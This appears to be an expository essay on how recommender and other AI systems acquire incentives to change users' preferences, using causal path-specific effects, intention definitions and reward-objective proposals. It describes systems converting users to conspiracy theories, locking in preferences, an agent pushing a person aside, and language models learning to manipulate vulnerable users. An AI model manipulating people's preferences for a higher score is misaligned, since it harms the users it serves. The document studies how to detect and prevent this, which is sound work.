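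Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions to explain why we need functions and not only averages. To predict one thing from another, we only need to know how they are associated. To predict what an intervention will do, we must also know which way the arrows run. To work out what would have happened in a case we have already observed, we need the functions as well. Suppose a trial finds that pushing clips cuts the share of viewers who prefer documentaries from 70% to 20%. Perhaps 50% of viewers switched to clips and nobody switched the other way. Or perhaps 60% switched to clips and another 10%, tired of clips, switched to documentaries. The averages would be the same, but in the second case the recommender would have changed the tastes of 70% of viewers rather than 50%. The functions above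 assume that nobody switches to documentaries.

### Holding preferences at the baseline

The baseline policy leaves tastes alone and supplies documentaries at 0.5. Under this policy, 70% of viewers want documentaries, and half of them find a good one. The other 30% want clips, and 95% of them find good ones. The share of viewers who get what they want is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.635.

If the company pushes clips and changes nothing else, the share rises to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. If it raises documentary supply to 0.8 and leaves tastes alone, the share rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.845. Pushing clips is slightly better by the company's own measure, and probably cheaper.

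To separate the routes, we let the policy change but give each viewer the preference she would have had at the baseline. Write d for the new policy, d₀ for the baseline, P(d) for a viewer's preference under policy d, and U(d, p) for her utility when the policy is d and her preference is p. With E for the average over all viewers, the gain by service is

E[U(d, P(d₀))] − E[U(d₀, P(d₀))].

Pushing clips does not improve the supply of documentaries, so with preferences held at the baseline, the score stays at 0.635. Offering better documentaries still raises the score by the full 0.21.

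We can also do the reverse and change the preferences while the rest of the policy stays at the baseline. The gain by shaping is

E[U(d₀, P(d))] − E[U(d₀, P(d₀))],

which is 0.225 for pushing clips and 0 for better documentaries. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the gain by service a natural direct effect and the gain by shaping a natural indirect effect. Both are path-specific effects, which he defines for any causal graph. We choose some of the arrows and let the change in policy travel along them as usual. Along every other arrow, a variable receives the value it would have received at the baseline. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome that results.

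An easier calculation would fix everybody's preference at the same value, which Pearl calls a controlled effect. If all viewers wanted documentaries, the larger supply would be worth 0.3, and if they all wanted clips, it would be worth nothing. Neither figure describes the site's actual audience, whose tastes differ. In Pearl's example, a drug gives people headaches, and the aspirin they take for them affects how well the drug works. A manufacturer who plans to remove the headaches wants to know whether the drug will still work for patients who take only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The corresponding question about the recommender is what its policy would be worth if it could no longer change tastes.

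The share of viewers who get what they want can rise even though it would have fallen had their preferences stayed at the baseline. Suppose the company pushes clips and lets its documentary catalogue shrink until supply is 0.1. The share is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78, well above where it started. With preferences held at the baseline, it is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.355, which is 0.28 below where it started. Few viewers will complain, because most of those who would have missed the documentaries no longer want them.

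### When one policy uses both routes

Real policies rarely use only one route. Suppose the company raises documentary supply a little, to 0.6, and promotes clips a little, so that viewers' preferences split evenly between the two. The share who get what they want is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775, a gain of 0.14. Changing only supply would raise the share by 0.07, and changing only preferences would raise it by 0.09. These separate gains add up to 0.16, which is 0.02 more than the actual gain.

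| Policy | Prefer documentaries | Documentary supply | Get what they want | Total gain | Gain by service alone | Gain by shaping alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 0.5 | 0.635 | – | – | – | – |
| Push clips | 20% | 0.5 | 0.860 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Better documentaries | 70% | 0.8 | 0.845 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |
| Some of both | 50% | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.090 | −0.020 |
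| Push clips, neglect documentaries | 20% | 0.1 | 0.780 | 0.145 | −0.280 | 0.225 | 0.200 |

The functions show that the missing 0.02 comes from counting some viewers twice. Under the mixed policy, 20% of viewers switch to clips. A tenth of these, or 2% of all viewers, have luck numbers between 0.5 and 0.6, so they would have found nothing good at the baseline. The larger catalogue alone would have given them a documentary they wanted, and the change of taste alone would have given them clips they wanted. Each calculation therefore counts them as a gain, but they add to the total only once.

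We could divide the total effect between the two routes by adding them one after the other. If the better catalogue comes first, service gets 0.07 and shaping the remaining 0.07. If the shaping comes first, it gets 0.09 and service only 0.05. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed measures of this kind in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), they defined a "pure" direct effect, which is the same as Pearl's natural direct effect, and a "total" indirect effect, which is the rest of the total effect. The two shares then add up to the total, but their sizes depend on which route we add first, and nothing about the viewers settles the order.

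The 0.07 figure better measures how well the company served its viewers, because serving a preference means fitting the world to a preference that the subject has independently of the agent's plan. The figure is odd, though, because it includes documentaries that would have pleased viewers who, in the end, no longer wanted any. Someone who thinks that only present preferences matter will see no point in counting them. The calculation assumes, as some theories of welfare do, that a preference still counts after someone has removed it, so nobody can use it to argue for those theories.

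### What a trial can't measure

These calculations use what each viewer would prefer under two different policies, which no company knows. As Pearl points out with his drug example, holding each patient's aspirin at the untreated level during treatment would require observing the same patient both with and without the drug, and random assignment to two groups can't do this. A company can ask a viewer what she prefers before it changes the policy, but her baseline preference is the one she would have now after further months of the old policy, which she did not experience.

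Even if we knew her baseline preference, we would not know how well the new policy would have met it. Suppose one policy both pushes clips and raises documentary supply, and 80% of the viewers who stay loyal to documentaries find a good one. The score with preferences held at the baseline also depends on what share of the viewers who switched to clips would have found a good documentary if they had still wanted one. If that share is also 80%, the score is 0.845. If it is only 60%, the score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.745. A trial of this policy can't measure the share, because these viewers want clips under the policy.

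The company could test the larger catalogue without pushing clips, because these are separate parts of its policy. Often the parts can't be separated this way. For example, a single list of recommendations may both help someone find a documentary tonight and change what she looks for next month.

The alternative is to assume, as Pearl does, that the random inputs are independent, which lets the natural direct effect be derived from data. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, this approach requires stronger assumptions about what would have happened than other causal models do. Here the independence assumption would mean that how easily a viewer gives up documentaries is unrelated to how hard she is to please. That is doubtful, since people who rarely find a good documentary are probably among the first to give up looking.

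Ordinary usage records are weaker evidence of causation than a trial. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists conditions for drawing causal conclusions from records of people's preferences. One is that no unrecorded factor influences both what people saw and what they preferred. This condition fails when people write their own questions to a language model and then rate its replies. Medical experts, for example, get replies full of jargon because they ask about niche topics, and they also like jargon. Similarly, the viewers who see the most documentaries are largely those who went looking for them.

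Modelling several days adds a further difficulty. What a viewer watches on Monday depends on the recommender and affects her satisfaction on Tuesday, partly by changing her taste. We want to block that route but keep the others, such as her being halfway through a good series. The calculation therefore has to use the Monday viewing that the baseline would have produced for the effect through taste, and the viewing that the new policy produced for the other effects. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, we can recover natural direct and indirect effects from data only if the graph contains no such variable.

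In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) model a system that acts repeatedly on people's preferences. They conclude that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects they need beyond a single time step. A simulation can supply these effects because its programmer knows the functions relating the variables, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the simulation models people.

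### Choosing the baseline

Every figure so far depends on a baseline where 70% of viewers prefer documentaries. Suppose instead that last year's recommender had already brought this share down to 40%, and that the company takes last year's policy as its baseline. The company then counts the tastes it induced last year as tastes it ought to serve, so raising documentary supply to 0.8 is worth 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 instead of 0.21, and perfecting the supply of clips is worth 0.03 instead of 0.015.

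Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set a baseline. Designers can pick a default policy and simulate how preferences would develop under it, write down a rule for how preferences develop by themselves, or freeze preferences as they are at the start. Farquhar and colleagues consider a default policy the most principled choice if it is trustworthy. Designers can use data to estimate what viewers would come to prefer under a policy, but not to establish whether the policy is trustworthy. For example, a default that lists everything by date favours whoever releases the most. Freezing preferences is simpler, but it attributes every later change to the recommender, including changes that a viewer brought about herself.

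Holding preferences at the baseline is a value judgement. If a site introduces someone to string quartets and then plays them to her, this calculation gives it no credit, just as it would if the site had changed her taste by putting a pill in her tea. We could draw separate arrows for influence she welcomes and influence she would have resisted, and block only the second. Path-specific effects allow this because we can choose which arrows to block. But someone would first have to sort the influences, and every test of authenticity they could use fails in some cases.

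### An incentive to change preferences

The numbers measure what a policy achieved. Before anyone releases a system, it would also help to know whether changing people's preferences would raise its score. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive for this purpose. A system has this incentive over a variable when its influence on that variable is a means to its score. This is the case if setting only that variable to the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected score, whichever optimal policy the system followed.

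If the recommender can only keep to the baseline, push clips or improve documentaries, the optimal policy is to push clips, which scores 0.86. Resetting preferences to what they would have been at the baseline lowers the score to 0.635, so the recommender has an incentive to control preferences. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this comparison is a natural indirect effect. They also prove that a graph allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when it contains a chain of arrows from the decision through that variable to the utility. When there is such a chain, whether the incentive is present depends on the model's functions.

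The causal chain has to begin at the system's decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used a looser notion that covered any variable the system would gain by controlling, including variables it could not affect, such as the tastes viewers had before they visited the site. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises this notion for overstating the incentives that shape what a system does.

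A recommender would have this incentive even if it could convert only one viewer in 10,000, and Everitt and colleagues warn that their graphs cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. A system may also change preferences a great deal without having any incentive to do so. Suppose the site becomes so good at documentaries that people who want one succeed 95% of the time, just as those who want clips do. The score is then 0.95 whatever anyone prefers, so the incentive disappears, but the excellent documentaries may still win over most of the people who used to prefer clips. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, even random recommendations shifted users' preferences, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

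An incentive to control preferences can also be an incentive to keep them as they are. If a viewer would soon tire of clips on her own and want documentaries instead, a recommender that is bad at finding documentaries gains by keeping her interested in clips.

### What the system intends

These incentives concern optimal policies, which a particular system may not follow. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask why an agent chose the policy it did. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In one of their examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy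 the car, because he would still have burned down the garage if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

People often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient by itself. Someone may give to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax, and also end up on the charity's mailing list. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee a set of outcomes together, but require that no smaller set would do, which leaves out the mailing list. They guarantee these outcomes in a set of circumstances, which in the model are combinations of random inputs, and this set too must be no larger than it needs to be. For example, a spy may signal to submarines to lure them into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and the submarine enters a minefield by chance, that circumstance is left out, because the spy did not intentionally cause the outcome.

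By this definition, the recommender that pushes clips intends to change preferences when the baseline is its only alternative. The baseline scores 0.635, but if we guarantee the preferences that pushing clips would have produced, it scores 0.86, the same as pushing clips. The recommender does not intend every change it makes, though. Pushing clips converts 50% of viewers. Some of these would have found a good documentary anyway, and a few are too unlucky to find even a good clip, so converting them adds nothing to the score and is a side effect. The recommender intends to convert only the rest, whose luck numbers are between 0.5 and 0.95. They make up 22.5% of all viewers, which is exactly the gain in the score.

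The result also depends on which alternatives the choice is compared with. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), whose account Ward and colleagues build on, describes a man choosing between two equally paid jobs and no job. He takes the job that will impress his girlfriend, not the one that would please his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends to earn money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her.

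Their test identifies the variables that an agent intends to affect, but not the values it wants them to take. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended outcome must be the best for the agent among those that might result. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, objects that an outcome can be good enough to aim for without being the best.

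Ward and colleagues show that the requirement can also pick out an outcome the agent cannot control. In their example, a recommender scores when a user watches, which he does if a video suits him or is addictive. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which gives the highest score, although the recommender cannot make him sleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends him to watch only when he is asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite and more sensible answer, because it excludes from the smallest set circumstances in which the recommender makes no difference.

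### Intention and actual causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They use Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which refines the usual test of whether the outcome would have occurred without the cause. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy was ready to throw his own rock if she hadn't. The usual test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause, because the bottle would have broken anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain that we may hold fixed any fact about what actually happened, such as that Billy didn't throw, and then ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw. The bottle would have stayed whole, so her throw was a cause.

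The same move helps with the cook who serves fish because his guest prefers it, unaware that his lamb has gone bad. If she had preferred lamb, he would have discovered the problem and still served fish. But if we hold fixed the fact that he didn't discover it and suppose that she preferred lamb, he serves lamb, so her preference was an actual cause of his serving fish. This gives us a rule for ignoring the bad lamb, but not for recognising Davidson's "right way", because actual causes include deviant ones, such as the climber's wish that caused his partner's fall.

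Ward and colleagues infer from the link to causation that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have occurred whatever it did. If the viewer's friends would have won her over to clips by now whatever policy the recommender followed, then the recommender did not intentionally convert her, even if its clips were what changed her preference. This seems too lenient. We would not normally say that Suzy broke the bottle unintentionally just because she knew that Billy was standing by to break it.

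Ward and colleagues also prove that their definition has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In any graph with such a chain, the agent can have this intention under some choice of functions, but the chain alone does not show that a given system has it.

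### The nephew and the climber in the model

Ward and colleagues apply their definition to the nephew who sets out to kill his uncle and accidentally runs him over. The definition uses the nephew's own model of the world, in which his uncle and the pedestrian he hits are different people. In that model, no chain of arrows leads from hitting the pedestrian to anything the nephew wants, so he did not intend to hit the pedestrian. Similar reasoning applies to the gunman whose stray shot stampedes the pigs, since his model contains no pigs.

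This explains only the mistaken identity, and the nephew's agitation was a separate fault. Suppose he recognises his uncle in the road, and the sight makes his hands shake so badly that he swerves into him. His own model now includes the chain. If we treat the swerve as his decision, the definition counts the killing as intentional, because he would have been just as happy to drive straight on had his uncle been certain to die anyway. The same is true of the climber, who knows exactly what loosening his hold will do.

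Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the climber example. They hold that nobody intends an action unless another action was possible, and they argue that the climber had no alternative by the time he let go, any more than an epileptic has during a seizure. In a structural causal influence model, we could represent this by making his grip a chance variable that depends on his nerves. This gives the right verdict, but only because we had already judged that his nerves, not he, opened his hand. The formal definition can exclude accidents between a movement and its result, but it relies on whoever draws the model to exclude those between the mind and the movement. This matters less for a recommender, because its engineers can identify the output that counts as its decision.

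### Side effects that the agent foresees

Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only the outcomes an agent aims at. The law often goes further. Ashton borrows an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, and by the formal definitions he does not directly intend their deaths. But he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in English law it can be enough for murder. Since *R v Woollin*, a jury may infer intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it.

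Ashton's formal version counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold, either given the action or given that the agent achieves its aim. The second condition covers a bomber who acts for money but whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but if he collects his money, they will have died.

Ashton argues in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) that algorithms are more likely to commit what would be crimes as side effects than by aiming at them. Oblique intent should also be easier to establish, because the test doesn't refer to the agent's utility, and an outsider with good predictions could apply it. The test would cover a recommender whose score ignored changes of taste but whose recommendations were practically certain to cause them.

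Whether the result is virtually certain depends on how we describe it. When the company pushes clips, a viewer who would otherwise have preferred documentaries has about a 71% chance of switching, so that viewer's switch is not virtually certain. But if there are a million such viewers, it is virtually certain that several hundred thousand of them will switch.

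## Training an AI system without rewarding it for changing preferences

An engineer who finds that a recommender scores higher in training by changing viewers' tastes can try to change the scoring. She then has to decide which of a viewer's judgements over time the score should record. A viewer may want documentaries when they sign up, clips by the summer and something else next year, and a policy that pleases them at one of these times may appal them at another.

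Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to compare the possible answers. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process. At each step, a system observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action. A single fixed reward function determines the reward at every step. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

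The dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a variable, θ, for the person's state, meaning whatever affects how she rates things. This state can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because existing methods of learning what people want cannot fully separate these. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's action affects which θ comes next. The same step may therefore earn 100 under one θ and −100 under another, so the designer has to choose which ratings count, and the model makes it hard to do this without noticing. Once the designer has chosen, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again.

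### A system that converts Bob

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he remains one until the system does nothing for a step, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives the system 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives it 100 for showing them and −100 for doing nothing. Each set of ratings applies to both states, so natural Bob would not want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them.

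Suppose the system earns points at each step according to Bob's preferences at that time, much as a recommender collects clicks. Doing nothing earns 10 per step. The first push earns −100, and each later push earns 100. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and pushing throughout earns 100H − 200, so pushing earns more whenever H is 3 or more. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and pushing earns 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten steps they are 100 and 800.

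Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences, no chance events and no way to reverse the change. They prove that if the changed person can give more points per step in the long run than the original person ever would, a system with a long enough horizon does best by changing her. This is because the extra points add up over every later step and eventually outweigh the one-time loss from making the change.

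A defender of this way of scoring might say that if natural Bob minds being converted so much, his penalty for it should be larger. Natural Bob could raise the penalty in line with the horizon, so that converting him never improves the score. But converted Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Adding up points from different versions of a person can go wrong even when the versions agree on what they prefer. Suppose someone gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, but would give 25 and 20 if the system had already influenced him. Both versions would rather be left alone. A system that maximizes total points, scored at each step by his current version, will still influence him at every step except the last, because the changed version gives 20 points for being influenced and the original gives only 5 for being left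 alone. Nothing in the model guarantees that a point means the same to both versions.

### Looking less far ahead

Natural Bob is safe if the system plans only two steps ahead, which suggests using a short horizon. A system cannot learn a scheme that takes twenty steps if training only counts outcomes up to ten steps ahead, and a change of taste that initially reduces reward has less time to make up the loss.

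But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets clicks but loses the user's trust over time, so a system rewarded only for the next click will serve it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make viewing addictive.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but base each choice on the predicted length of the whole session. If engineers repeatedly retrain it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions become accurate enough, it will learn the policy that maximizes expected session length. The relevant horizon is then the longest one implicit in the company's measurements.

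### Eight objectives

Since no horizon removes every incentive to influence people, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in whose ratings they count.

| Objective | What it optimises | Rationale | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, rated by the person's preferences at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards making her easier to please |
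| Final reward | Every step, rated by her preferences at the end | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Every step, rated by her preferences at the start | Changing her preferences will not change the ratings | Can lock her preferences in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Every step, rated by the preferences she would have had by then without the system | Leaves room for her own development | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that course, and can still influence her for the worse |
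| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | Rules out influence, then serves her current wishes | Rules out welcome influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, rated by her current preferences | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
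| Privileged reward | Every step, rated by one chosen set of preferences, such as those she would have if fully informed | If one set is correct, the system should use it | Someone must choose the set, and serving it may lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no reachable preferences rate below inaction, and that cannot be improved for some without a loss to others | Protects every version of the person | Often permits only inaction |

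Developers already use methods that resemble some of these, usually without saying which they have chosen. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare answers after reading them, which resembles final reward, since an answer can win by flattering or persuading the reader. In Bob's case, final reward favours conversion even when there is only one step. If the system pushes, Bob is a believer by the time he gives the rating and awards 100, whereas natural Bob awards only 10 if the system does nothing.

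### Loyalty to an earlier self

Initial reward looks safer if natural Bob's ratings count throughout, because the system then leaves him alone. But if engineers first measured his preferences when he was already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep pushing. If he recovers by chance and asks the system to stop, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again each year may not help, because he will report wanting more of the pushing as long as it continues.

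Lock-in can also mean keeping people away from new experiences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person working together in the cooking video game *Overcooked*. At first she cares only about the score and delivering soup, but doing any task makes her like it more. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, because she might come to enjoy it and spend less time delivering soup.

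Maximizing initial reward can even change the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. Initial reward does not count those ratings, so the assistant gets the most reward by making him a poet and encouraging him to remain one indefinitely. Natural shifts reward gives the same result because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so every step is rated according to that ambition.

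Some people will think the assistant does Derek no wrong by getting him started. He knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people often admire this in artists. It is harder to defend the assistant for continuing after he has tried a poet's life and wants to leave it.

ParetoUD gives each version of Derek a veto. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score if the system follows policy π and every step is scored using preferences θ. A policy passes only if EU_θ(π) is at least as high as EU_θ(inaction) for every θ that some policy might bring about. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it cannot improve for some θ without making it worse for another.

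This rule permits some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves agree with the present Taylor that remaining undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career. For Bob and Derek, however, it allows only inaction.

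The word "reachable" makes the rule stricter for more persuasive systems. If a recommender could turn a viewer against documentaries, the rule would block improvements to the documentary catalogue because she would oppose them after that change, even if the recommender never intended to cause it. Restricting the rule to preferences that are likely or legitimate would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which ones those are.

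### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which will make her energetic. When tired, Diana rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. When energetic, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Energetic Diana also wants to be nudged even when she will be too tired to welcome it.

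These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the rules for moving between the two states. Many people would still let the trainer nudge Diana but forbid the other system to convert Bob. If they are right about both, no general objective that depends only on the mathematics can get both cases right. Privileged reward can, but only if someone chooses natural Bob and energetic Diana as the judges.

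One could object that the model leaves out the facts that separate the cases, namely that Bob acquires false beliefs while Diana gets some exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that designers could elicit everything morally relevant from people and express it as rewards. The ratings record how much each version of a person likes what happens, but not how that version came about, which is what matters on a historical account of authenticity.

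One could dispute the verdict on Diana, because a tired person may be right to want some peace. That dispute is about her autonomy, and more precise numbers would not resolve it.

### Ignoring what happens through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to train a system without having to say which preferences are good. They divide the world into parts for which designers can write a reward and parts they call delicate. It is hard to say what we want for a delicate part, and a system could easily harm it by deliberately acting on it. A user's political beliefs might be delicate, while the cost of sending her a video is not. The system learns from a path-specific objective, which counts the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate parts.

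For each decision, a simulation uses an assumption about how the system will act later. It scores each available action with the user's preferences held at their baseline, as in the calculation of the gain by service. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive over her preferences, provided the baseline does not depend on the action being scored.

The three baselines require different knowledge. A default policy requires a simulation of how people would have developed under it. A rule for how preferences develop requires someone who knows the rule. Freezing preferences requires only measuring them, but works best when they would have changed little anyway.

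Even with a good baseline, the method is safe only if changes the system has no incentive to cause are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this stability and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. A taste for short clips may be less stable.

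### An ice cream and a simulated website

Their first experiment was a simple game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives late and gets a reward of 1. The short path would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push him into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates as if he will stay where he is. Barging then appears to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long path, for a reward of 1. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two using a score that neither agent was trained on, which subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1.

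They also tested a path-specific agent that had a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path, which he was no longer blocking. Its average reward rose to 1.43, while its average score with the penalty included was 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues think we often want a system to adapt to changed circumstances in this way. This adaptability is more troubling in a recommender. If the recommender accidentally gives a viewer a taste for clips, and its baseline starts from her current preferences, it will keep recommending clips and have no incentive to help her recover her old taste.

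In this game, the designers could have added a penalty for barging. The second experiment dealt with users' preferences, and nobody knew how to write a suitable penalty for changing those. It used a simulated website built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks learned to recommend articles that users would click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users grew more interested in the topics the site showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful ones.

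Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that decided which networks to copy. They tried freezing preferences at their starting values, simulating preferences under random recommendations, and assuming that each user's preference for their favourite topic would grow slightly at every step. Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the version with random recommendations slowed it marginally more. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as much as before, which they intended because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service.

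The drift did not stop, however. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. The simulation assumes this effect, so we cannot use it to estimate how much real tastes would change.

Derek's case shows that a change can be harmful even if the system has no incentive to cause it. A path-specific objective that holds his ambition at its default course still rewards the assistant for making him a poet. It gives no reward for making him hate poetry, but he ends up hating it anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore define an incentive for influence more broadly than an instrumental control incentive. An objective creates an incentive for influence, in their sense, whenever every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently from how they would under inaction, whether or not the difference raises the score.

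### Related methods

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are closely related to theirs. Everitt and colleagues had suggested learning a model of a user's preferences, freezing it and using it to reward the recommender. This amounts to a path-specific objective with preferences frozen at their current values. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues proposed uninfluenceable reward learning, in which a system learns what people want while it acts, but its actions must not affect what it learns. One way to ensure this is to base the reward on what would have happened if the system had not acted.

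Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that any change one recommender causes usually benefits another. Each recommender eventually returns to the same groups, so the incentive to change preferences is weaker but still present. In the simulated website, context swapping reduced preference drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

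All these methods depend on a description of what would have happened otherwise. In another approach from 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalised recommenders for "unnatural" preference shifts, and treated the shifts that random recommendations would cause as natural. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning promising but poorly executed. Random recommendations are convenient to simulate, but they are an odd model of natural development, since few people left to themselves would watch videos at random. The same doubt applies to the random baseline that performed best in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation.

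### Limiting the amount of change

If side effects remain after the incentive has gone, designers can also limit the change itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit of this kind, which they call bounded influence. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy and calls the distance between them at time t the divergence, Δ(t). A policy is acceptable only if

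Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t.

Kanwal and Tran intend B to limit the total change and δ to limit its speed, but the second condition does not limit speed. Suppose a viewer's taste for clips would stay at 30 on a 100-point scale under the baseline. One recommender raises it to 40 on the first day and keeps it there, while another raises it by one point a day for ten days. The largest divergence is 10 in both cases, so any δ that permits one permits the other. To limit speed, the condition would have to restrict how much the divergence can grow from one day to the next.

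Under the first condition, a change in taste also keeps using up the budget for as long as the new taste lasts. The sudden change uses 100 units over the ten days and the gradual one uses 55. After a hundred days, the sudden change has used 1,000 units, although the person's taste hasn't changed since the first day. A lasting love of string quartets would eventually exhaust any fixed budget too, unless the baseline would also have produced it.

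Averages can also hide large changes. If a recommender is equally likely to move a viewer's taste for clips from 30 to 10 or to 50, her expected taste is still 30 and the divergence is zero. Averaging over users has the same problem. If 2% of users moved by 50 points and nobody else moved, the average would move by just one point. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on simulated user feedback could learn to manipulate vulnerable users even when these made up only 2% of the total.

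Kanwal and Tran suggest several constraints besides bounded influence. One is that a system should not, on average, make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. This would separate Bob from Diana, since conspiracy theories usually involve false beliefs and a nudge to exercise doesn't have to. But it does so by adding a standard of truth to the ratings, as we would expect from Carroll and colleagues' argument.

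### Who sets the limits

Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the measure of distance and the values of B and δ, because these depend on moral commitments as well as facts. In some settings the baseline might be minimal intervention, while for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's current course is harmful, as in addiction. A strict limit would then prevent the system from helping to treat the addiction.

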